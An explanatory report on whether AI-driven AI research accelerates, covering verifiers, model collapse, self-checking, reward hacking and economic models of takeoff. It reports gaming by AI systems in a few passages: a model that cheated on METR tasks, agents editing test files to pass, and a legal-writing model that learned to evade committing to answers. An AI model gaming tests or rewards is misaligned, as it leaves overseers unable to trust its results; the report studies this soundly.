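# Feedback loops that could sustain or stall AI-driven AI research

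## How AI research feeds back into AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. As of November 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents (models that act over many steps, using tools and programs) at AI companies wrote and ran code, repaired research infrastructure and carried out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. A feedback loop is any route by which better AI yields something, such as data, code, findings or chips, that makes the next AI better.

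Specialists disagree about how far these feedback loops will advance AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the question in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, records no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid rise in capabilities, while others see AI in the laboratory as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. New data may not resolve the disagreement because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

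### Good's inference and the step it skips

The argument for runaway growth goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

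Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but they don't specify how long the design takes or how large the improvement is. An intelligence explosion depends on both. Suppose each new machine designs twice as fast as the one before it, but each further improvement takes three times as much design work. Then each round takes one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows even though, as Good said, each machine is better than its predecessor.

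Designing a new AI system may also be only part of the work of producing it. If each system needs a three-month training run, even an infinitely fast designer still needs three months per round. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems that speed up AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop, but even they acknowledge that researchers might need fast-growing computing power to discover better algorithms and that training time might hold progress back. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, roughly that research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement and that nothing else runs short first.

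### What a frontier model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Today's frontier models are large language models, which the Belfer Center defines as deep learning models trained on large text collections to interpret and generate text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build these models from several components, and AI can work on each of them.

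Developers collect text, code and other data, then clean it, which is much harder than scraping websites, as the online primer *Understanding AI* points out. The architecture is the layout of the neural network, which determines how numbers flow through it. All current frontier models use the Transformer architecture, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main training run, or pretraining, then passes the data through the network repeatedly, each time slightly adjusting the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output.

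Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. In instruction tuning, the model learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. These tasks are set in simulated workplaces called environments. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a finance expert designs a data room, the spreadsheets and the criteria for success. The blogger writes that AI companies buy such environments by the thousands.

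A scaffold, also called a harness, is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that turns a finished model into an agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, note that people can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside, and that the agent can edit it too. The model is trained and run on specialised chips in data centres.

### The build-and-test cycle

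Every component improves through the same cycle. A person or an AI proposes a change, builds it, tests it, and keeps or discards it. The next round builds on the changes that were kept.

Anthropic runs a small version of this cycle as a standard test of each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Speed and the checks determine which version is better, whereas in other settings a person or another model judges. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

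Even so, the speed test does not close a loop, because the small model trains faster but Claude is no better at speeding up code than it was at the start. A loop closes only if the faster code, or the technique behind it, is used to build the next Claude. Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in another survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They hold that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, which requires that gains in a system strengthen its capacity to produce later gains.

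In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved system also contributes more to the next improvement. Some authors reserve the term for the fully automated case. Anthropic applies it to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and the AI Security Institute likewise ties it to a process that needs no human intervention. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead says that recursion begins when people give an AI the problem of redesigning its own "cognitive algorithms".

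The main loops differ in what they change and in how long a round takes. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

- Search over code and architectures: a model edits a program, a scaffold or a network design → a test or a timed run scores the result → the best versions seed the next edits. Minutes for a code edit, days or weeks where scoring means training a network.
- Agent-run research: agents propose a hypothesis → run experiments → report findings → developers build the findings into the next model. Hours to weeks for a project, months until a new model benefits.
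- Generated data: a model writes or labels examples → a filter removes bad ones → a new model trains on the rest. Days for a batch of post-training data, months for a full pretraining run.
- Chip design: AI tools help to lay out circuits → a factory makes the chips → the chips train and run later models. A year or more.
- Chip production: AI raises demand for chips or helps to make them → manufacturers build and equip new factories → more chips become available. Several years.

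The effect of a feedback loop depends on the gain from each round as well as the number of rounds. In the three years that a chip factory might take to build, a program that needs ten minutes per edit could go through more than 150,000 rounds in sequence. This speed makes the software loops look dominant and is one reason why much of the debate concerns software alone. But a search can exhaust the easy speedups in an afternoon, whereas a new factory adds computing power that every other loop can use.

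### Computing power and algorithmic efficiency

AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used for the final training runs of models the company plans to use or sell. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, mostly on smaller models. Inference compute is used to run finished models, both for customers and, increasingly, as the company's own research agents. All three draw largely on the same chips, so a company that uses more chips to run its agents has fewer left for the agents' experiments.

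In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress depends entirely on how much compute the AI systems have, or on how quickly they find ways to use less.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a quarter of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A company can keep the savings, or it can spend the same budget and get roughly the model that four times as many chips would have produced under the old method. Research findings can therefore substitute for hardware, which is why some people think software progress could drive further software progress even with a fixed number of chips. Savings on inference matter too, since they let the same chips run more research agents.

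### Two yardsticks for capability

Whether progress is speeding up depends on what one measures. Two measures recur in the debate.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, so it pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records their times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents then attempt each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, analysts fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and the agent's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours.

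By this measure, progress has been very fast. Anthropic's essay cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. The human times come from people with little prior context, more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier work.

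The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results. The summary also covers METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust.

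The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids dependence on a single set of tasks. A benchmark, meaning a standard test, is informative only for a while: early models all fail it, later ones nearly all pass. The index stitches many benchmarks together, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, using models that have taken several of them to work out how the tests compare in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the statistics from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

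$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability (its index value), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is a slope that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. When $C$ equals $D$ the expected score is 50%. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope, a rise in the index from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score from 48% to 72%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, the same rise lifts it only from 49% to 59%.

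The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in the trend are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, a line of models that gains points at a steady rate has an exponentially growing time horizon, which a reader who sees only the time-horizon curve may mistake for acceleration. Because the index is built from benchmarks, developers who tune models to do well on particular benchmarks also inflate their index scores. Both the index and the time horizon measure what models can do, but not how much of the improvement came from AI's own contribution to research rather than from more chips or more people.

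### Help, full automation and acceleration

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often conflate three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI does all of it, and that progress speeds itself up.

Few people dispute that AI helps with AI research. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026.

Full automation is a much stronger claim, and it isn't true today. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing which goals to pursue. Good made a similar distinction in 1965, in a remark reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He said machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

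AI could help with AI research, or even fully automate it, without making progress accelerate. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if each discovery took more work than the last. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve itself, but he thinks that, on current data, the feedback loop is several times too weak for even fully autonomous self-improvement to keep accelerating. Progress could also accelerate without full automation. Anthropic expects gains to compound even if people continue to set the research directions, because each person would direct far more work than before. If progress speeds up only because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more researchers, AI is not sustaining the acceleration.

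Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, as Naam describes the theory, each generation of AI builds a better successor more quickly than the last one did, and AI reaches superintelligence within a year, months or even days. A slow takeoff takes many years. Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that self-improvement is real and expects rapid progress at the frontier for a year or more, but he does not think self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff.

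## What makes feedback external or self-referential

Every build-and-test cycle depends on a verifier, meaning whatever decides that one output is right or better than another. Feedback is external when something other than the system's own judgement fixes its value. If a rewritten program finishes in 40 seconds instead of 60, the processor and the clock settle the matter, whatever the model expected. Feedback is self-referential when the system under improvement, or a close copy of it, produces the signal and nothing independent corrects it. A model that writes an essay, grades it and trains on the grade gets only self-referential feedback. (Some theorists, among them Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use "self-referential" for a program that can access its own description. A program like that could still get all its feedback from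 outside.)

### Feedback without people

Whether feedback is external is a separate question from whether people take part. Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates the changes: a person who reviews each one, people who only audit the results, or nobody. This measures autonomy, and an autonomous loop can still have external feedback. In Absolute Zero, a training method discussed in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model sets itself coding tasks and solves them without human-written problems or solutions. The computer runs the code, and the result determines the reward. Conversely, a loop can include a person and still have nearly self-referential feedback, as when a manager approves each new version after reading only the model's own account of its test results.

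Deployed systems often mix external and self-referential feedback. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer-service model for food delivery that retrains on its own failures. The model serves as its own teacher, with a copy that has seen a diagnosis of the mistake and a checked repair training a copy that hasn't. But an outside frontier model makes the diagnosis, executed business records show whether a simulated refund went through, and a person approves every release. Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the GPT-5.4 agent that the model was meant to replace. Those figures relied heavily on a model judge, and accuracy in simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. The best evidence that the loop worked is customer satisfaction, which went from 4.6 percentage points below the GPT-5.4 agent's to 1.7 points above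 it.

### Four questions to put to a signal

Independence isn't enough to make a signal useful. Four questions cover most of what matters:

- Is the signal independent of the system? If the system's beliefs changed and nothing else did, would the verdict stay the same?
- Can the system tamper with it? An agent that can edit the test files can pass any test.
- How close is it to what the developers want?
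- What does it cost in money and time?

The table grades nine common signals. The costs are rough and leave out the work of setting the signal up.

| Signal | Independent? | Open to tampering? | Close to the goal? | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Only through bugs in the checker | Exact for the formal statement, no guide to whether the theorem matters | Usually seconds |
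| Timed run | Yes | Yes, if the agent can reach the timer or recognise the inputs | Close, if the workload is realistic | Seconds to hours |
| Chip measurement | Yes | Hardly | Very close | Months, if someone must first make the chip |
| Held-out human text | Yes | Only if the text leaks into training | Distant: it rewards predicting words | Almost nothing |
| Benchmark score | Yes, if the answers are fixed | Through leaked answers | A narrow sample of the goal | Minutes to hours |
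| User behaviour | Mostly | Yes, through flattery | Mixed, as people also return to what merely pleases them | Days to weeks |
| Human rating | Mostly | Yes, through persuasive errors | Close where raters can judge the work | Minutes to hours of paid time |
| Model as judge | Partly, hardly at all for a close copy | Yes, through phrasing that the judge favours | As close as the judge is competent | Seconds |
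| Majority vote among a model's own answers | No | Yes, by always giving the same answer | Close only where the model is usually right | A few extra answers |

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest as feedback signals, followed by tests and other executed code, then model judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that loops using higher-ranked signals have improved systems more, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. But the highest-ranked signals cover the fewest tasks.

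A single scale also hides differences that affect a loop's speed. A chip measurement is as independent as a proof check but can take a million times longer. Held-out human text is independent and takes almost no effort to use, and He and colleagues note that it offers trillions of words to predict. But a model can get very good at predicting what people write without getting better at finding out whether it's true.

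### Self-play and self-written tests

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, trained only on games that it played against itself, but its feedback was external because the rules of Go determined who won each game. The program could not influence how the winner was determined, and checking the result took little computation. The result also measured exactly what the program was meant to do, which was win. Only the opponent was self-referential, so a weakness that both sides shared might never be exploited in training.

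Tests that a model writes for its own code look external but may not be. The output is external because a computer runs the code, but the test compares that output with an expected value that the model supplied. If the model has misread the task, it can make the same mistake in both the function and the test, and the incorrect function then passes.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models' tests catch faults when written before or after the code. They had five models attempt programming tasks ten times each, and kept wrong solutions that ran without crashing and failed at most half of the reference tests. The models' tests caught about 25% of the faults when written before any code, but only about 14% when written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference. Apparently models treat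 existing code as evidence of what the code ought to do. In the worst case, a test passes on the buggy program and fails on the corrected one, so a loop that trained on such tests would reward the bug. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls these tests "misguided".

Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately selected faults that were hard to find, which partly explains the low detection rates. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports detection rates of at most about 30% even when the models received inputs that trigger the fault and a description of the intended behaviour. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), by contrast, model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real historical bugs in Python projects, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. This comparison favours the models, because the human tests were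 general-purpose and the models received relevant context for each case. The models also had not just introduced these bugs themselves, which may partly explain why their tests did so much better.

### The argument that a closed loop must degrade

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, offers a mathematical argument that AI can't improve itself indefinitely by learning from its own output. It has three premises:

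- A model's output holds no information about the world beyond what the model already has.
- Greater competence requires more information about the world.
- A system that improves itself autonomously must come to rely almost entirely on its own output.

It follows that an autonomous system can't keep getting better. Zenil adds that it will get worse, because each model is an imperfect copy of the last. Let $P$ be the distribution of real data and $Q_t$ the distribution of what the model produces in round $t$. The next model trains on a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of fresh real data:

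$$P'_t=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)Q_t$$

If each model reproduced its training mixture perfectly, any constant share $\alpha > 0$ of fresh data would shrink the initial error toward zero. Each round would multiply the error by $1-\alpha$, so with 10% fresh data it would fall to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

With no fresh data ($\alpha=0$), rare items disappear. A phrase that occurs in one sentence out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences, and once it's gone, later models can't relearn it from the data. The model's averages also drift, because every round adds a small random error and there is no fresh data to pull the next model back towards the truth. The variance of this drift keeps growing, whereas with 10% fresh data it would level off at about five times the variance of a single round's error.

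The premise that a model's output holds no new information rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, $Z$ can't carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. "From $Y$ alone" is a strong condition. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of problems right, and a proof checker or a laboratory test removes the wrong answers. The next model then trains only on correct answers, although the old model wrote all of them. The filter added the new information, at most one bit for each decision to accept or reject an answer. A later version of Zenil's paper counts such selection as part of the learning system when independent evidence backs it.

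The theorem also uses a measure of information that ignores how much computation is needed to extract it. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so by this measure writing them out adds no information, even though someone who can't factor the product would learn a lot from seeing them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore proposes measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. A model that works on a problem for hours and then trains on its conclusion may gain information this way, provided the conclusion is right.

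Fields differ in how much new information competence requires. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, and axioms determine which theorems follow from them, so extra computation can stand in for extra data. Thinking alone won't reveal how hot a new chip runs or what users will tolerate. AI research includes both kinds of problem. Making a given calculation faster mostly takes search and timing, but researchers usually have to test whether a training method that works on a small model also works on a large one.

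The weakest premise concerns autonomy. In the first version of the paper, Zenil equates an autonomous system with one whose share of fresh outside data falls towards zero. But a system that runs its own experiments keeps getting fresh outside data, even without people. Zenil does make an exception for tasks where a formal, executable environment encodes the truth, and objects that no perfect verifier exists for language or the physical world. That's true, but filtering with an imperfect verifier still raises the average quality if the verifier is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one. In the later version, Zenil is more cautious. He no longer denies that a neural network can produce a novel proposition, and asks instead whether a proposal survives a test "whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs".

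The argument holds for pure self-imitation, and experiments on model collapse (the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output) support it in that case. It doesn't apply to loops with external feedback, which AI companies mostly rely on. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how little outside correction is enough.

### When a model checks its own work

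A model can improve somewhat even without an outside signal, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. A model that checks answers better than it produces them can write many, keep the ones it judges correct and train on those.

Researchers call the available gain the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

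$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from a generator $f$, and $J(f_g)$ is the average quality after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from the open models of the time. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its own answers raised this to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, even though the checking rules are simple. On trivia questions, the gain from filtering was close to zero at every model size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. When the researchers repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gain almost vanished within two or three rounds, about equally fast for small and large models. The models' answers also became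 less varied, perhaps because the filter removed rare correct answers.

Those models are old, and the trivia result needs a correction. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and in most cases further training closed the gap. Training on unrelated facts reopened it because recall faded faster than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same progression on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither state nor recognise facts with little web coverage, could only recognise those with more, and could do both for those with plenty.

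A gap for facts therefore exists while a model has only partly learned them. It's less clear that a model could use this gap to improve itself, because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models reject plausible errors supplied by someone else, and a model may find its own errors harder to spot. Recognition can also fail. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model can't filter outdated answers out of its training data.

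Advanced mathematics looks more promising. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human experts marked each step of model-written solutions to difficult open-ended problems, and the models then judged their own steps. Their judgments were correct more often than their steps were. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as its steps were correct, so a model that beats that rate must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

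But the gap narrows as the generator improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers are much less likely to detect errors made by stronger models, and Song and colleagues had found the same when they paired models of different sizes. A stronger verifier widens the gap again. A loop that relies on self-checking therefore needs the model to improve at checking as fast as it improves at producing, which isn't guaranteed.

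Majority voting is the simplest self-check. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. On three test sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the majority answer was right more often than a single answer. But training on the majority answer can reinforce mistakes. In the idealised case that He and colleagues analyse, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, whether or not that answer is right. If the constant is two, an answer that starts with 40% of the votes has 57% after one update, 73% after two and 96% after five.

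He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems in this way. At first it did as well as a model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a related experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using the model's confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

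Small sets of problems caused much less trouble. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a general habit, such as preferring a certain number, is rewarded on every problem, while knowledge of one problem is rewarded only on that problem, so with enough problems the habit outweighs the knowledge. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem and the vote is unanimous.

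A little outside evidence can have a large effect, though. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in round three restarted progress.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

External feedback avoids this trap. As He and colleagues point out, a compiler doesn't become a weaker verifier as models improve. However, its results can become a worse guide to what the developers wanted. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In AI this leads to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

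A benchmark score is external because other people wrote the questions and fixed the answers, but it's only a proxy for broader ability. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores are usually more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this relation fails for learned evaluators. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

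*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a classification of Goodhart's law into four variants. In the regressional variant, the winner's score is partly luck. If real quality and measurement noise vary equally and follow normal distributions, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is noise. The highest scorer out of 1,000 is still a sensible pick, but it will be less good than it looks. In the extremal variant, a relation between score and quality that holds in the normal range fails outside it. In the causal variant, score and quality are only correlated. Good answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In the adversarial variant, a system seeks out the gap between score and goal, for example by editing the tests.

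Noise makes the gains smaller than they appear, but the other variants can make the system worse. The best-known evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose work the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises. They optimised a model's answers against an imperfect reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, and scored the results with a stronger reward model that served as the gold standard. With enough optimisation, the gold-standard score fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and picked the one the imperfect model scored highest, so reward hacking doesn't require an AI that intends to cheat.

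In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model with a reward for surface features of legal writing and no penalty for declining to answer. The paper proves that the best strategy under such a reward is never to commit to a conclusion, and the model learned that strategy. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and jargon. Its score rose on test cases it hadn't trained on, but its legal reasoning didn't improve.

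Goodhart's law is a particular problem for recursive self-improvement because a more capable system is also a stronger optimiser. A test suite that was good enough for last year's model may have flaws that this year's model exploits. Developers can use checks that the system never trains on, as Jiang and colleagues do by keeping their evaluation cases separate from the failures used for learning. They can also write new tests, but that takes skilled work each time, and if the model writes them instead, the feedback becomes partly self-referential again.

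For AI research as a whole, the signal closest to the goal is whether the next full-scale model is better. That signal is external and hard to fake, but each measurement takes months and a frontier training run. Day to day, researchers and their agents have to optimise substitutes that take less time and compute, such as benchmark scores and results on small models. The harder they optimise those, the less they can learn about the large model from a good result.

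## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

With a good verifier, developers can tell whether a change made their system better. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much each improvement hastens the next. Economists have long studied this question for other technologies, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI.

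### Why the threshold is one

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays constant, it works as an exponent, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply yearly discoveries by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4.

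Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $\dot A$ be how much $A$ rises per month. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $A$ doubled roughly every nine months.

Existing ideas can speed up the discovery of new ones by giving researchers better tools, or slow it down because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The net effect is captured by the elasticity of the rate of new ideas, $\dot A$, with respect to the stock of existing ideas, $A$. Suppose $A$ has just doubled. To double again, it must grow by twice as much as it did last time. If $\dot A$ has also doubled, the next doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential. The next doubling takes less time if $\dot A$ has more than doubled, and more time if it has less than doubled.

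If the elasticity is above one, growth keeps accelerating even when people and computing power stay fixed. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software, including AI, have also found that accumulated ideas aren't enough on their own to sustain acceleration.

### Adding up the loops

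AI adds another route, because better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple rule for combining routes: multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the loops, and compare the total with one. If $C$ is AI capability, progress accelerates when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

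- $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ is the direct effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient and training compute stays the same.
- $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ is the percentage by which algorithmic research speeds up when AI capability rises by 1%.

The choice of units for capability doesn't affect the result. If analysts squared every capability score, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ would double and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ halve, leaving their product unchanged. The hard part is estimating how strongly research responds to capability, which two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the most uncertain relationship in the model. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the total to exceed one.

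In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.35%. The total is $0.5+0.35\times2=1.2$. When $A$ doubles, $\dot A$ rises by a factor of $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, while the increase needed for the next doubling only doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 87% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, about 7.7 times the length of the first.

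Now suppose research responds by 0.2% instead of 0.35%. The total falls to 0.9, and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before. The table compares the two cases with steady exponential growth, with time measured in units of the first doubling time.

| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
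|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 41.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The three cases diverge enormously in the end, but not at first. Even a loop that fades delivers a 32-fold gain in less than six times the length of the first doubling. It would be hard to tell early on which case applied, since the length of the second doubling differs by only about 20% between the top and bottom rows. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

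Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee dramatic change soon. With a total of 1.01, the doubling times again have a finite sum, but that sum is about 145 times the first doubling time. If the first doubling took nine months, the curve would take more than a century to reach infinity.

### The return to research effort

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI laboratory, so forecasters rely on what human researchers have achieved. Eth and Davidson use the return to research effort, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative effort on it doubles. "Software" here covers everything except hardware, including training methods, data and scaffolds.

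Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. If $r$ is exactly one, the work required and the research capacity both double, so the pace stays constant. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and if $r$ is 3, each takes about 63% as long. Under the loop rule, the total elasticity is $2-1/r$, so the accelerating example above corresponds to an $r$ of 1.25.

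Until AI does all the research, an $r$ above one isn't enough for progress to accelerate, because doubling the quality of software less than doubles the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply $r$ by the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithms improve by 1%. If $r$ is 1.4 but effort rises by only 0.3%, the product is 0.42 and progress fades. Their rough calibration puts the product for today's loops below one, though it is rising.

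When progress has been steady, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson calculate this for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an $r$ of about 4. They advise taking that figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

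They put more weight on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

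Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better scaffolds and post-training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth, so they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario with fixed hardware.

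This range runs from clear fading, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last, to clear acceleration, where each takes about 71% as long. The adjustments are as large as the measured values and are mostly based on judgment.

The measurements are weak too. A headcount doesn't measure whether the average researcher became better or worse. The image recognition study measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas how many AI researchers a chip can run depends on the compute needed to run one. The growth of algorithmic efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates that include a threefold gain a year for pretraining and a tenfold gain for all software. If research effort triples every year, $r$ is 1 under the lower estimate and 2.1 under the higher one.

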